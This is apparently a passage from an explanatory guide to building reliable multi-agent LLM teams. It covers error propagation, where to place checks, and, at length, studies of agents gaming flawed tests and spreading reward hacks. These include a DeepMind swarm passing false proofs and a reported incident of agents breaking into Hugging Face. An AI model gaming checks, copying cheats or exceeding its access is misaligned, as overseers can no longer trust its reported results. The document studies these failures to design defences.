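The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. An agent needs to know only the current position of the disks, not the history. Every agent's instructions included the correct strategy, and a program can check whether two moves are identical. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle. They use it to test whether a model can carry out a known procedure for a very long time, which they distinguish from the insight needed to find one.

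Reading one number from one paper comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because the paper contains the evidence and a program can compare two readings. Deciding which trials are similar enough to combine fits them poorly, because it depends on many papers and several answers may be defensible. Converting currencies, filling in forms and renaming a variable throughout a program are also promising tasks, but designing the program is not.

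Even on suitable tasks, voting can fail on a few confusing cases. If a table's layout makes each reader choose the wrong column 60% of the time, the right number wins only 23% of the time with $k = 3$ and 16% with $k = 4$.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software vendor Lyzr, calculates that a vote among five agents reduces a 5% error rate to 0.11%. Like the jury theorem, the calculation assumes that errors are independent, which the paper justifies mainly by the use of different random seeds. But if all five agents fail on the same 1% of cases, the error rate can't fall below 1%, nine times the paper's figure. Shared failures are a realistic concern, given the 67 models that all failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems.

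### How far one faulty agent's mistakes travel

Most teams neither split their work into tiny steps nor vote on each one, so their resistance to errors depends on which agents receive the faulty work. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems doing four kinds of work. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it produced subtle errors or inserted errors into its messages.

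| Structure | Average drop in score |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical: an agent above the others compares their answers | 5.5% |
| Flat: agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to its top agent, which sees several answers to the same question. This is plausible, but they tested only two systems for each structure, and those systems also differ in other ways. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also old. The kind of work mattered about as much as the structure. Scores fell by 22.6% in programming but only 4.7% in translation, where a slightly worse sentence doesn't make the others wrong.

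Subtle errors did more damage than obvious ones. Teams were better at fixing syntax errors than code that ran but did the wrong thing. Some teams improved after the researchers inserted an error, because another agent noticed it and asked for a correction, which also fixed an older error. But a false comment that a bug had been fixed led all six systems to accept code that still contained it. A checker should therefore run the code before reading what its author wrote about it.

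A faulty agent does more harm when it assigns work than when it carries it out. In the MetaGPT system, the programming score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference in two centralised systems. An error that started with the orchestrator reached every agent, but one that started with a worker had to get past the orchestrator first and reached only 9.7% of agents in one system and 15.9% in the other.

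In another experiment, Xie and colleagues gave the first agent instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source. In five of six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, including in teams with a reviewer or tester. This is close to a worst case, because agents have good reason to believe their own instructions. When the researchers instead put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result in most of the frameworks.

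They model the spread much as one would model an infection. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an agent adopts an error after reading it from one colleague, and $\delta$ the chance that an agent drops it again in a given round. In a team of $n$ agents that all read each other, the expected number holding the error is at first multiplied in each round by

$$1-\delta+\beta(n-1).$$

The fitted values for decentralised teams were $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$. With four agents, the number holding the error roughly doubles in the first round. Agents rarely dropped the error, so a designer can't rely on the team to correct itself and has to lower $\beta$ by stopping errors before other agents read them.

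*From Spark to Fire* also measured how much work is spoiled before an error is corrected. The count was one round when the correction came at the second step and 3.9 rounds when it came at the sixth. The count has to rise with delay because it is cumulative, but someone still has to redo that work.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), however, found that when some members sent false information, groups of language-model agents were more reliable than groups of traditional software agents across various network structures. Language-model agents can judge whether a message makes sense, which a simple program can't. But the results of Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues suggest that agents often don't use this ability unless the system requires them to.

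### Why agents accept errors they could have caught

A wrong message from one agent can override another agent's correct answer, even when the second agent has good evidence of its own. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent everything it needed to answer a question, then compared its answers with and without a message from another agent. Across five models and five sets of questions, the message overturned 297 of the 2,667 answers that the agent got right alone (11.1%). In the worst combination of model and question set, it overturned 32%. The researchers examined 82 of the overturned answers and found that the agent had copied the specific wrong answer in the message in 77 of them.

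Messages also corrected answers that the agent would have got wrong. When the agent had its own evidence, the two effects almost cancelled out, and messages lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Passing results forward therefore didn't provide the automatic cross-check that many designers expect.

The obvious remedies did little. Labelling the message as unverified output made no clear difference, and neither did telling the agent to put the evidence first. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. In the reasoning the researchers read, agents typically cited the right evidence but still gave the other agent's wrong answer. Letting the agent answer before showing it the message didn't protect its answer either.

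This last result means that a checker may change its number after seeing the reader's, even if it read the paper first. A program should therefore save the checker's first number and compare the two numbers itself.

More capable models can be less robust to another agent's errors. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted faults in teams of agents. One fault, "blind trust", was an instruction to accept another agent's instructions unconditionally. With this fault, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness and the weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, according to Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026). Meiklejohn's explanation is that GPT-5 is better at following instructions, including bad ones. The agents were told to trust, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-5 is more gullible by default. But it does mean designers shouldn't write "always follow the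 orchestrator" and rely on a strong model to make sensible exceptions.

Letting agents challenge or correct each other's messages can undo most of the damage from a faulty agent. Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on a programming team that scored 76.2 with no faulty members and 43.3 with one. Telling every agent that it may challenge what it receives raised the score to 70.7. The second remedy, an extra agent that inspected and corrected all messages, raised it to 74.4. Together they raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. When no member was faulty, the instruction to challenge alone lowered the score by 1.6 points, probably because of unnecessary objections.

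### Where to place the checks

Checks are most useful just before many agents start to rely on something, which is why the shared instructions are checked first in the sleeping pill example.

In a chain, the alternatives are to check every step or only the final result. Take the twenty-step job again, with a checker that catches 80% of faulty work and sends it back until it passes:

| Checking | Result right | Steps of work, on average |
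|---|---|---|
| After every step | 81% | 21 |
| Only at the end | 74% | 41 |

Checking only at the end means repeating far more steps, because one early error means redoing all twenty. But it needs only about two checks, compared with 21 when every step is checked. If a check takes as much work as a step, the two methods take about the same amount of work overall. Quick automatic checks should therefore run after every step, for example to confirm that a row has a dose, a unit, a plausible number and a page reference. Checks that take more work belong at the handoffs, where another agent is about to build on the work, and before any action that nobody can undo.

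Xie and colleagues' remedy follows a similar rule. Their software splits every message into single claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that agree with the record and sends back those that contradict it, along with the conflicting evidence. On the middle of its three settings, it fully verifies a new claim only if the claim comes from an agent that summarises, combines or decides for others. It passes on other new claims labelled as unconfirmed. The software also limits how many times it can return a message, to prevent a loop. It kept the planted errors out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

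The right check also depends on the fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injected 15,882 communication faults into teams of agents, and the task failed in 80.2% of cases. When an action fails to run, the system can handle the failure where it happens or use another route. When information is wrong or incomplete, resending the same message doesn't help. Someone has to check the message's meaning and sometimes fetch the information again from the source.

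### What independence a checker needs

A checker needs its own access to the source. If the agent reading the source copies a table into a message and gets one column wrong, a checker that sees only the message will find no discrepancy. The checker should also know the standard the work has to meet, but not the worker's reasoning, for the same reason that Cognition's code reviewer starts with an empty context.

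The checker's mistakes also have to differ from the worker's. A second checker that catches 80% of what the first one missed would raise the twenty-step job's success rate from 82% to 96%, but only if its misses were unrelated to the first one's. A program that recalculates a total or compares units is more likely to meet that condition than another model, because programs and models fail for different reasons.

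What happens after the check matters too. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, pointing out exactly where an error was helped the agent far more than a general warning, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help at all. The researchers also tested removing suspect messages altogether. If removing a wrong message gains $g$ points and removing a right one loses $l$, then removal pays only when the share of suspect messages that are really wrong exceeds

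$$\frac{l}{g+l}.$$

On questions about databases, $g$ was 10.9 and $l$ about 21, so the detector had to be right 66% of the time. On another set, where wrong messages did little damage, it had to be right 94% of the time. A checker that can't be right often enough should leave the message in place and request a second reading. A different agent should do that reading, because on the questions with wrong messages, having a different model answer without the message gained another 10.9 to 24.1 points.

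### When the central checker is the problem

A single checker can easily become the slowest part of the team. Twelve readers at ten minutes a paper produce 72 numbers an hour. If a check takes two minutes, one checker can handle only 30 an hour, and a job that should take 3 hours and 20 minutes takes more than eight hours. Three checkers could keep up, and they don't need to talk to each other because each row can be checked on its own. If that is too expensive, the system can check every row automatically and have agents reread only the rows that fail, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample gives an estimate of how many errors remain in the rows that no agent reread.

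A central checker can also introduce its own errors, which Banu's bound leaves out. In the example with three programmers, the reviewer raises the share of good results from 72.9% to 85.7%. If the reviewer spoils more than 15% of the results that pass through it, the team would do better without it.

The risk is greatest when the orchestrator also does the checking. If it tells the readers to record hours of sleep when the conclusion needs minutes, it will probably accept the numbers they send back because they match what it asked for. Having a different agent check the work against the original request, rather than the orchestrator's version of it, avoids this problem. The readers should also be able to report a problem with their instructions directly to a person.

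Finally, the designer has to decide what happens when the checker crashes or runs out of budget. Letting work through unchecked allows the other agents to continue, which may be acceptable for a draft. For the sleeping-pill table, though, the rows should stay marked "unchecked" so that the agent combining the numbers waits until they have been checked.

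## Keeping cheating from spreading between agents

Cheating spreads because other agents can see that it works, whereas an honest error spreads because the agents that receive it don't notice it. Suppose the automatic check on the sleeping-pill table accepts a row only if it contains a number of minutes, but paper 88 reports sleep only as a percentage. The reading agent invents a gain of 18 minutes and adds a page number, and the check accepts the row. If the other eleven reading agents can see this, the next one to get stuck on such a paper can do the same.

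### When a cheat multiplies

Let $c$ be the number of agents that read each published piece of work, and $p$ the chance that a reader copies a cheat it finds there. One cheat then leads on average to

$$R = cp$$

new ones, and cheating grows if $R$ is above 1. With six readers and a chance of 0.2, $R$ is 1.2, so each round brings 20% more cheats than the one before. A warning that halves the chance lowers $R$ to 0.6. By the same sum as for agents that create agents, one cheat then leads to 2.5 in total, counting itself. Cutting the readers from six to three has the same effect.

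Even when $R$ is 1.2, a single cheat often doesn't spread far. If the six readers decide independently, the chain dies out about 63% of the time, so one run without widespread cheating is poor evidence that a team is safe.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a version of $R$ for agents that learn from examples of work that passed. Each agent reads $k$ examples. It cheats with probability $\theta$ if exactly one of them is a cheat, and succeeds with probability $u$ if none is. For a small number of cheats,

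$$R = \frac{k\theta}{u}.$$

The $u$ appears because only passing work becomes an example. When few agents succeed honestly, there are fewer examples, so more agents read each cheat. With $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, $R$ is about 0.6 on an easy task where agents succeed 80% of the time, and cheating fades. On a hard task where they succeed 30% of the time, $R$ is about 1.7 and cheating grows.

Hu and colleagues observed cheating spread in chains of agents, where each agent learned from the previous agent's passing solutions. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally reduced the share of cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, it became more common as the agents added increasingly persuasive comments to the code to justify the cheat. When another model, Qwen3-235B, could retry the tasks it had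 failed, it cheated on 82.8% of them after reading code from the sixth step of that chain, compared with 15.8% after reading the original cheater's code.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how readily agents copy a cheat. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. They included 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked.

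Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with visible tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could follow the rules by handing in a correct program and letting the faulty test fail, or by pointing out that the test was wrong. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

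In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. A program usually marked each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The results below are for one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and come from several experiments.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task, and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
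| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because each team worked on one problem throughout and the first cheats appear on problems where cheating is easy or tempting. Vaid avoided this bias in another experiment by planting the cheats. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-5.6-Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate went from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6-Terra's from 17% to 58%. These effects are still very large, and testing each agent alone would have missed them.

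The second row of the table shows how cheating started without any example. In teams whose instructions included that sentence, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 team agents (6%) did. Agents seem to have read the sentence as permission, though a designer might write it only to explain the process.

### Why rejecting a cheat isn't enough

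When a cheat is accepted, other agents learn both that it is allowed and how to do it. Vaid tried to separate these effects by keeping the cheat identical and changing only its label. Agents copied it far more often when the record marked it accepted, which supports the idea that permission matters. But in the same experiments, most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked rejected but still showed how to do.

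The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. The nearest comparison comes from a different experiment, in which 7% of agents cheated when working alone.

A measurement inside the small open model Llama-3.1-8B weakly supports the same conclusion. Vaid trained a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating is allowed), agents scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels, but the confidence intervals overlap.

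Changing how the record was presented had mixed results. A header marking it as for information only lowered GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 86% to just 80%. A note that the test was faulty lowered it to 44%, perhaps because the agent no longer had to choose between the rule and an apparently valid test. The same note lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's rate only from 95% to 81%.

Software that looks for copied code wouldn't have caught much of the cheating in Vaid's first experiment, because the idea spread between agents and every agent that cheated wrote its own version.

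### Why 44% isn't a chance per contact

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. In every network, one planted agent cheated in each round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%.

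It is tempting to put 0.44 into the spreading model, which would give $R = 6 \times 0.44 = 2.6$. But "at least one" includes agents with two, four or six cheating neighbours. If an agent has $j$ of them and copies each with probability $p$, it cheats with probability

$$1-(1-p)^j.$$

A rate of 44% then corresponds to $p = 0.44$ with one cheating neighbour, 0.18 with three and 0.09 with six.

Some agents with cheating neighbours would also have cheated anyway. The planted cheater had at most six neighbours among the 191 agents that weren't planted, or about 3%, yet 11% cheated in the round after it, so most of them can't have copied it. Honest failures may have contributed, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none that saw an empty record. Cheating also grew more slowly than the model would predict, rising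 from 11% to 30% in three rounds, which is a factor of about 1.4 per round rather than 2.6.

An experiment that shows each agent exactly one cheat gives a better estimate of $p$. Vaid ran one using an unlabelled record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Vaid also added warnings from honest agents to the team chat. The last column shows what $R$ would be if six agents read each piece of work.

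| Warnings | Agents that cheated | $R$ with six readers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 of 80 (76%) | 4.6 |
| One | 12 of 80 (15%) | 0.9 |
| Two | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 0.15 |

These values are somewhat too high, because a few of the agents would have cheated without an example. They also come from one model on a particular set of problems. On the second problem in the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the same model in the same arrangement can have an $R$ of practically zero.

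The study has other limits. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6-Luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are much better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Twenty-seven minutes in a shared library

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at Google DeepMind in which cheating arose without the researchers introducing it. According to Clark's *Import AI 472*, the team gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and told them that any attempt to bypass verification would earn no credit. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system automatically added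 every proof that passed the grader.

In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 of the conjectures properly. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader. Over the next 27 minutes, false proofs of the other 34 passed, and no problems were left. The agents fell into four groups:

- 9% used the flaw despite the rule;
- 5% refused at first and then used it;
- 24% refused and objected;
- 62% never noticed, and were still working on real proofs when the problems ran out.

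When 100 agents read one library, $R$ exceeds 1 once each has slightly more than a 1% chance of copying. The task's rules also made copying attractive. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that each problem went permanently to the first agent whose proof passed, so honest agents lost problems they were still working on. One agent saw false proofs go unpunished and concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff. The cheating also recurred in independent runs.

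The objectors outnumbered the cheaters by 24 to 14 and had the evidence, but they couldn't remove a false proof or dispute a claim. They alerted their peers, boycotted the work and filed detailed bug reports through a feedback channel that they thought reached the organisers, but nobody read it until the run was over. As The Next Web points out, the open library that spread the cheat also let the objectors discover it, so closing the library would have removed their means of auditing the work.

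In 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents trying to do well on an internal test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret board and eventually broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The incident was not part of a planned study of cheating. Some agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, but Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour spread between agents.

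### Which models copy

Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite of Vaid, whose results might suggest choosing a Claude model over an OpenAI one. They trained two small open-weight models until both cheated on programming tasks, then showed the passing code to 14 other models as examples from a teammate. One source model's cheat resembled ordinary testing software, and the other's looked out of place. The table gives the share of tasks on which some of the 14 models cheated after seeing ten examples.

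| Model | Cheat resembling testing software | Cheat that looked out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two studies didn't test the same model versions, and versions from one company differ a lot. The tasks differed too. Vaid's agents could not pass honestly, and the cheat they saw solved the exact problem they were given. Hu's agents could sometimes pass honestly, and to use the cheat they saw, they had to adapt it from another task.

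A low cheating rate on the first attempt can also mislead. When GPT-5.5 received the results of its failed tests and tried again, it cheated on 24.9% of the tasks it had failed, again with ten examples of the cheat that resembled testing software. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes a small test with three agents and a shared message board, in which a model called Sol made no forbidden edits whether or not it saw a peer's violation go unpunished. I don't think any ranking of models is stable enough to design around. A team needs its own trial, with the exact model version, the kind of work it will do and at least one round of feedback.

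Cheating can also pass from planner to coder. When Hu and colleagues had a cheating model write plans instead of code, every coding model they tried sometimes carried out the cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 10.2% to 13.5% of tasks. An orchestrator can also increase a cheater's share of the team's work without cheating itself. Several orchestrators in the study assigned more tasks to the cheating coder than to an honest version of the same model, because the cheater's record of passed tests looked better.

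### Why planted ideas are easier to stop

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about a related danger, ideas that instruct an agent to pass them on. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI, and the researchers used a language model to evolve more contagious versions over several generations. Some spread through a team of six coding agents. Others survived a chain of brief meetings in which the software cleared each agent's context between sessions.

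But harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and adding a paragraph about such ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost immune to them. The protection held even when the researchers bred new versions of the ideas to get past it, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the idea. The same methods of spreading ideas failed on a local copy of a social network for agents, where unrelated posts diluted the message and agents trusted it less. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

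This doesn't contradict Vaid, because the two studies differ in what an agent gains. Taking up the cause of whales doesn't help an agent finish its task, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that having a task made infected agents forget to pass the idea on. Cheating does get the task marked as finished. Every agent in Vaid's experiments and in the DeepMind run had instructions not to cheat, and many cheated once they saw that it worked. Anderson also suggests that these planted ideas may have been easy to stop partly because realistic ones are hard to simulate. A warning in the instructions uses few tokens and is worth including, but a team whose checks have flaws also needs other safeguards.

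### What may enter the shared record

The most useful rule is to check work before other agents can read it, using a different test from the one the worker could see. Vaid recommends marking work accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In a Lean project, the grader would add a proof to the library only after a second, stricter check. This delays honest work slightly, but in the DeepMind run even a delay of some minutes would have mattered little compared with losing 34 problems.

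A model that checks for cheating shouldn't see whether the work passed the automatic test. Most of the reviewers Hu and colleagues tested let more cheats through when they saw the test result. Asking the coding agent to review its own work also reduced cheating for every model they tried, though most still cheated sometimes.

Reviewers reject honest work too, which weakens the protection when agents learn from a fixed number of examples. Suppose a checker lets through a share $f$ of cheats and a share $g$ of honest work. Cheats then make up a larger part of what is left if $g$ is low, and $R$ changes to

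$$R \times \frac{f}{g}.$$

If $R$ starts at 1.2, a checker that passes 10% of cheats and 90% of honest work lowers it to 0.13. A checker that passes 50% of cheats and 60% of honest work lowers it only to 1.0.

Designers should remove rejected cheats from the record that other agents read, because labeling a cheat as rejected leaves the method visible. Nobody has tested this directly, and Vaid lists it as a question for future research, but it follows from the finding that 34% of agents cheated after the reviewer had rejected the cheats. Designers can keep the rejected work where only people and checkers can read it. Other agents may still need to know that an attempt failed, so the record can include a short note that gives the reason but not the code.

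It also helps to give agents an honest way to finish. Vaid's agents could report a faulty test, but the record marked anything that failed the test as rejected. In the sleeping-pill table, entering "not reported in minutes" should close the row, so the agent reading paper 88 gains nothing by inventing a number. A checker should then confirm the entry against the paper, because otherwise agents could use it to skip difficult papers.

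Often the easiest thing to change is how many agents read each other's work. The twelve sleeping-pill readers use separate files, so $c$ is already zero among them. The agent that combines the results still reads everything, but it does a different job, and inventing a row wouldn't help it. Programmers and mathematicians who build on each other's work can't separate their agents this completely, so they have to rely more on the check.

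### Warnings and complaints

Honest agents should be able to warn the team through its chat before the record marks a cheat as accepted. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it accepted. A message in the team chat cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents, while an honest agent's note above its own code in the record had almost no effect.

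These results suggest that a warning should do more than inform other agents. It could also suspend the item it names, so that nobody can read it until a checker has reviewed it. A mistaken or hostile agent could then suspend good work, so each agent needs a limit on how many of its suspended items can await review at once.

Someone also has to read the complaints. In the DeepMind run, a person who checked the feedback channel once an hour could have missed the whole episode. A program that pauses publication when two agents report the same flaw would react within seconds, and a person could then decide whether the report is right. Agents should get a reply too, since some in the run took the silence to mean that the rule had no force.

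Google DeepMind has since tested giving the agents stronger powers. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports on the follow-up, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, which ran more than 200 simulations, again with 100 agents and 71 conjectures. When agents had no means of enforcement, 44% to 50% of proofs were false. When they could bring cases before juries of their peers, they retracted every false proof and expelled every offender without punishing an honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to watch each other.

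The system failed when about half the agents belonged to a dishonest coalition, which took over the juries and used them to remove honest agents. If juries have five members chosen at random and 14% of the agents are dishonest, as in the first DeepMind run, dishonest agents hold a majority on about 2% of juries. That rises to 16% of juries when 30% of the agents are dishonest, and to half when 50% are. Each honest agent they expel raises their share. Independent juries and a designated "police" jury resisted takeover better. A company that owns all its agents can avoid the problem by leaving the verdict to a program or a person outside the team.

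Preventing misconduct works better than punishing it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of agents that could steal from, intimidate and attack each other. In some runs, software blocked crimes before they took effect, while in others it allowed them and sanctioned the offenders afterwards. With a strict rule, blocking prevented every crime by design. Sanctions didn't change the offenders' behaviour, and in one of the studies the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them, which is a reason to keep complaints private.

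All the agents in that town ran on Grok, one agent committed most of the crimes because of its prompt, and the three researchers had designed the rule system that issued the refusals. Still, the result fits the DeepMind follow-up, where offenders lost their place in the team. Taking away an agent's access works whether or not the agent responds to punishment.

### Starting the next task with a fresh context

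An agent that has seen a cheat on one task may be more likely to cheat on the next. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Clearing the context therefore removed most of the difference, but it did not prevent the cheating that occurs even when agents have not seen a cheat.

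Ideas that agents store in files survive better when the file is part of their standing instructions. In the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents could edit a file that the software inserted into their standing instructions each time they started. Agents that had stored an idea there passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had stored it in an ordinary file. According to the spreading model, the idea needs about two meetings per agent to keep spreading in the first case and about six in the second. Agents should therefore not be able to edit their own standing instructions without approval.

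A fresh context also loses useful experience, such as which publishers put their results in an appendix. The designer can keep that experience by having a checker approve a short list of facts to pass on. For the sleeping-pill team, the list might include "papers from this laboratory report sleep in hours", which a checker can confirm from a paper. It should leave out advice such as "rows with a page number always pass".

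## Testing the whole system and tracing its failures

The safeguards described so far can interfere with each other. Hiding rejected work keeps agents from copying a cheat, but an agent that can't see a failed attempt may repeat it. Limiting how many times a checker can send a number back for correction prevents an endless loop, but leaves some numbers wrong. Testing the parts separately won't reveal these effects, so the finished system needs to be tested too. The comparison with a single agent comes first, because a team that can't beat one agent doesn't need the later tests.

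| Test | For the 240 papers | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One agent with the same tools and tokens | One agent and the team both read 50 papers that a person has already read | Whether the team gets more numbers right or finishes sooner |
| 2. The team with one part removed | The same papers without the checker, then without the orchestrator | Parts whose removal changes nothing |
| 3. Planted errors | A row has 21 minutes instead of 12; the instructions ask for hours; a paper gives no figure in minutes; a publisher refuses downloads | How far each error travels and what stops it |
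| 4. A growing team | Three readers, then six, then twelve | Tokens, time and errors at each size |
| 5. Limited release with full logs | One real review, with a person approving the conclusion | Failures that nobody thought to plant |

### Running the five tests

In the first test, the single agent should get as many tokens as the whole team, a condition that even Kim and colleagues' comparison met only approximately. Both should read the same papers so that the designer can count only those that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the team alone was right on eight papers and the single agent alone on two. If they were equally good, luck would still produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, and a split of nine to one or more uneven about 2% of the time.

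Removing one part at a time doesn't show the value of parts that back each other up. If an automatic check and a checking agent both catch the same wrong units, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. The designer should also remove them together.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran debates on the same questions and changed one factor at a time. Letting agents look up evidence lowered the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference, and neither did giving the agents explicit roles. Adding a supervisor made agents switch back and forth less but didn't reduce failures overall. A designer who tested only the complete system might have attributed the search tool's benefit to the team of agents.

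Who&When Pro is a useful example of how to plant errors. *ReCast* (2026) reports that it was built by injecting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 runs that failed as a result. A designer should also keep the runs that still succeeded, because they show which errors the team can tolerate. Real mistakes from the team's own logs are better to plant than invented ones, which can be too easy to spot.

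Catching a few planted errors is weak evidence that the team rarely misses them. If the team catches all $n$ errors of one type, its true miss rate for that type could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 15% after 20 errors and 5% after 60.

Adding agents also tests the resources they depend on. Twelve readers may overload a shared computer or exceed a publisher's download limit even if three did not. If the designer tests one set of team sizes with a fixed total token budget and another with a fixed budget per agent, the results will also separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more tokens.

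In the limited release, the log has to let someone restart the run from any step, so it must include each agent's exact context, every tool call with its result, the model version, and every version of each shared file. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any hard error signal. A person should therefore check a random sample of the jobs that seem to have gone well. If 5% of those jobs actually failed, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

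### What 1,642 logs contain

Once there are logs, people need common names for the failures in them. The most widely used set is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read 150 logs from five frameworks and wrote down the failures they saw, without a preset list. The logs averaged more than 15,000 lines, and the work took each expert more than 20 hours. Three annotators then labelled 15 of the logs independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

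The result was 14 failure modes in three groups. OpenAI's o1 model then applied the labels to 1,642 logs from seven frameworks.

| Group | Failure modes, with each one's share |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps 15.7%; not recognising when to stop 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; losing conversation history 2.8%; disobeying a role 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning 13.2%; drifting from the task 7.4%; not asking for clarification 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
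| Verification (23.5%) | Checking wrongly 9.1%; checking partly or not at all 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so each is a percentage of all the failures o1 labelled, not the percentage of runs with that failure. The shares also depend on which logs were collected, and 46% of the logs came from ChatDev and MetaGPT, the two simulated software companies from 2023. On a test set, o1's labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77. About one in six of o1's labels was wrong, and o1 missed nearly a quarter of the failures the experts had marked.

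Repeating steps and not recognising when to stop together make up 28% of the labels, which is a good reason to set up stopping rules early. The 0.85% for withholding information is less informative, because a labeller is more likely to miss a fact that an agent never mentioned than a repeated message, and most of these tasks didn't give agents separate facts.

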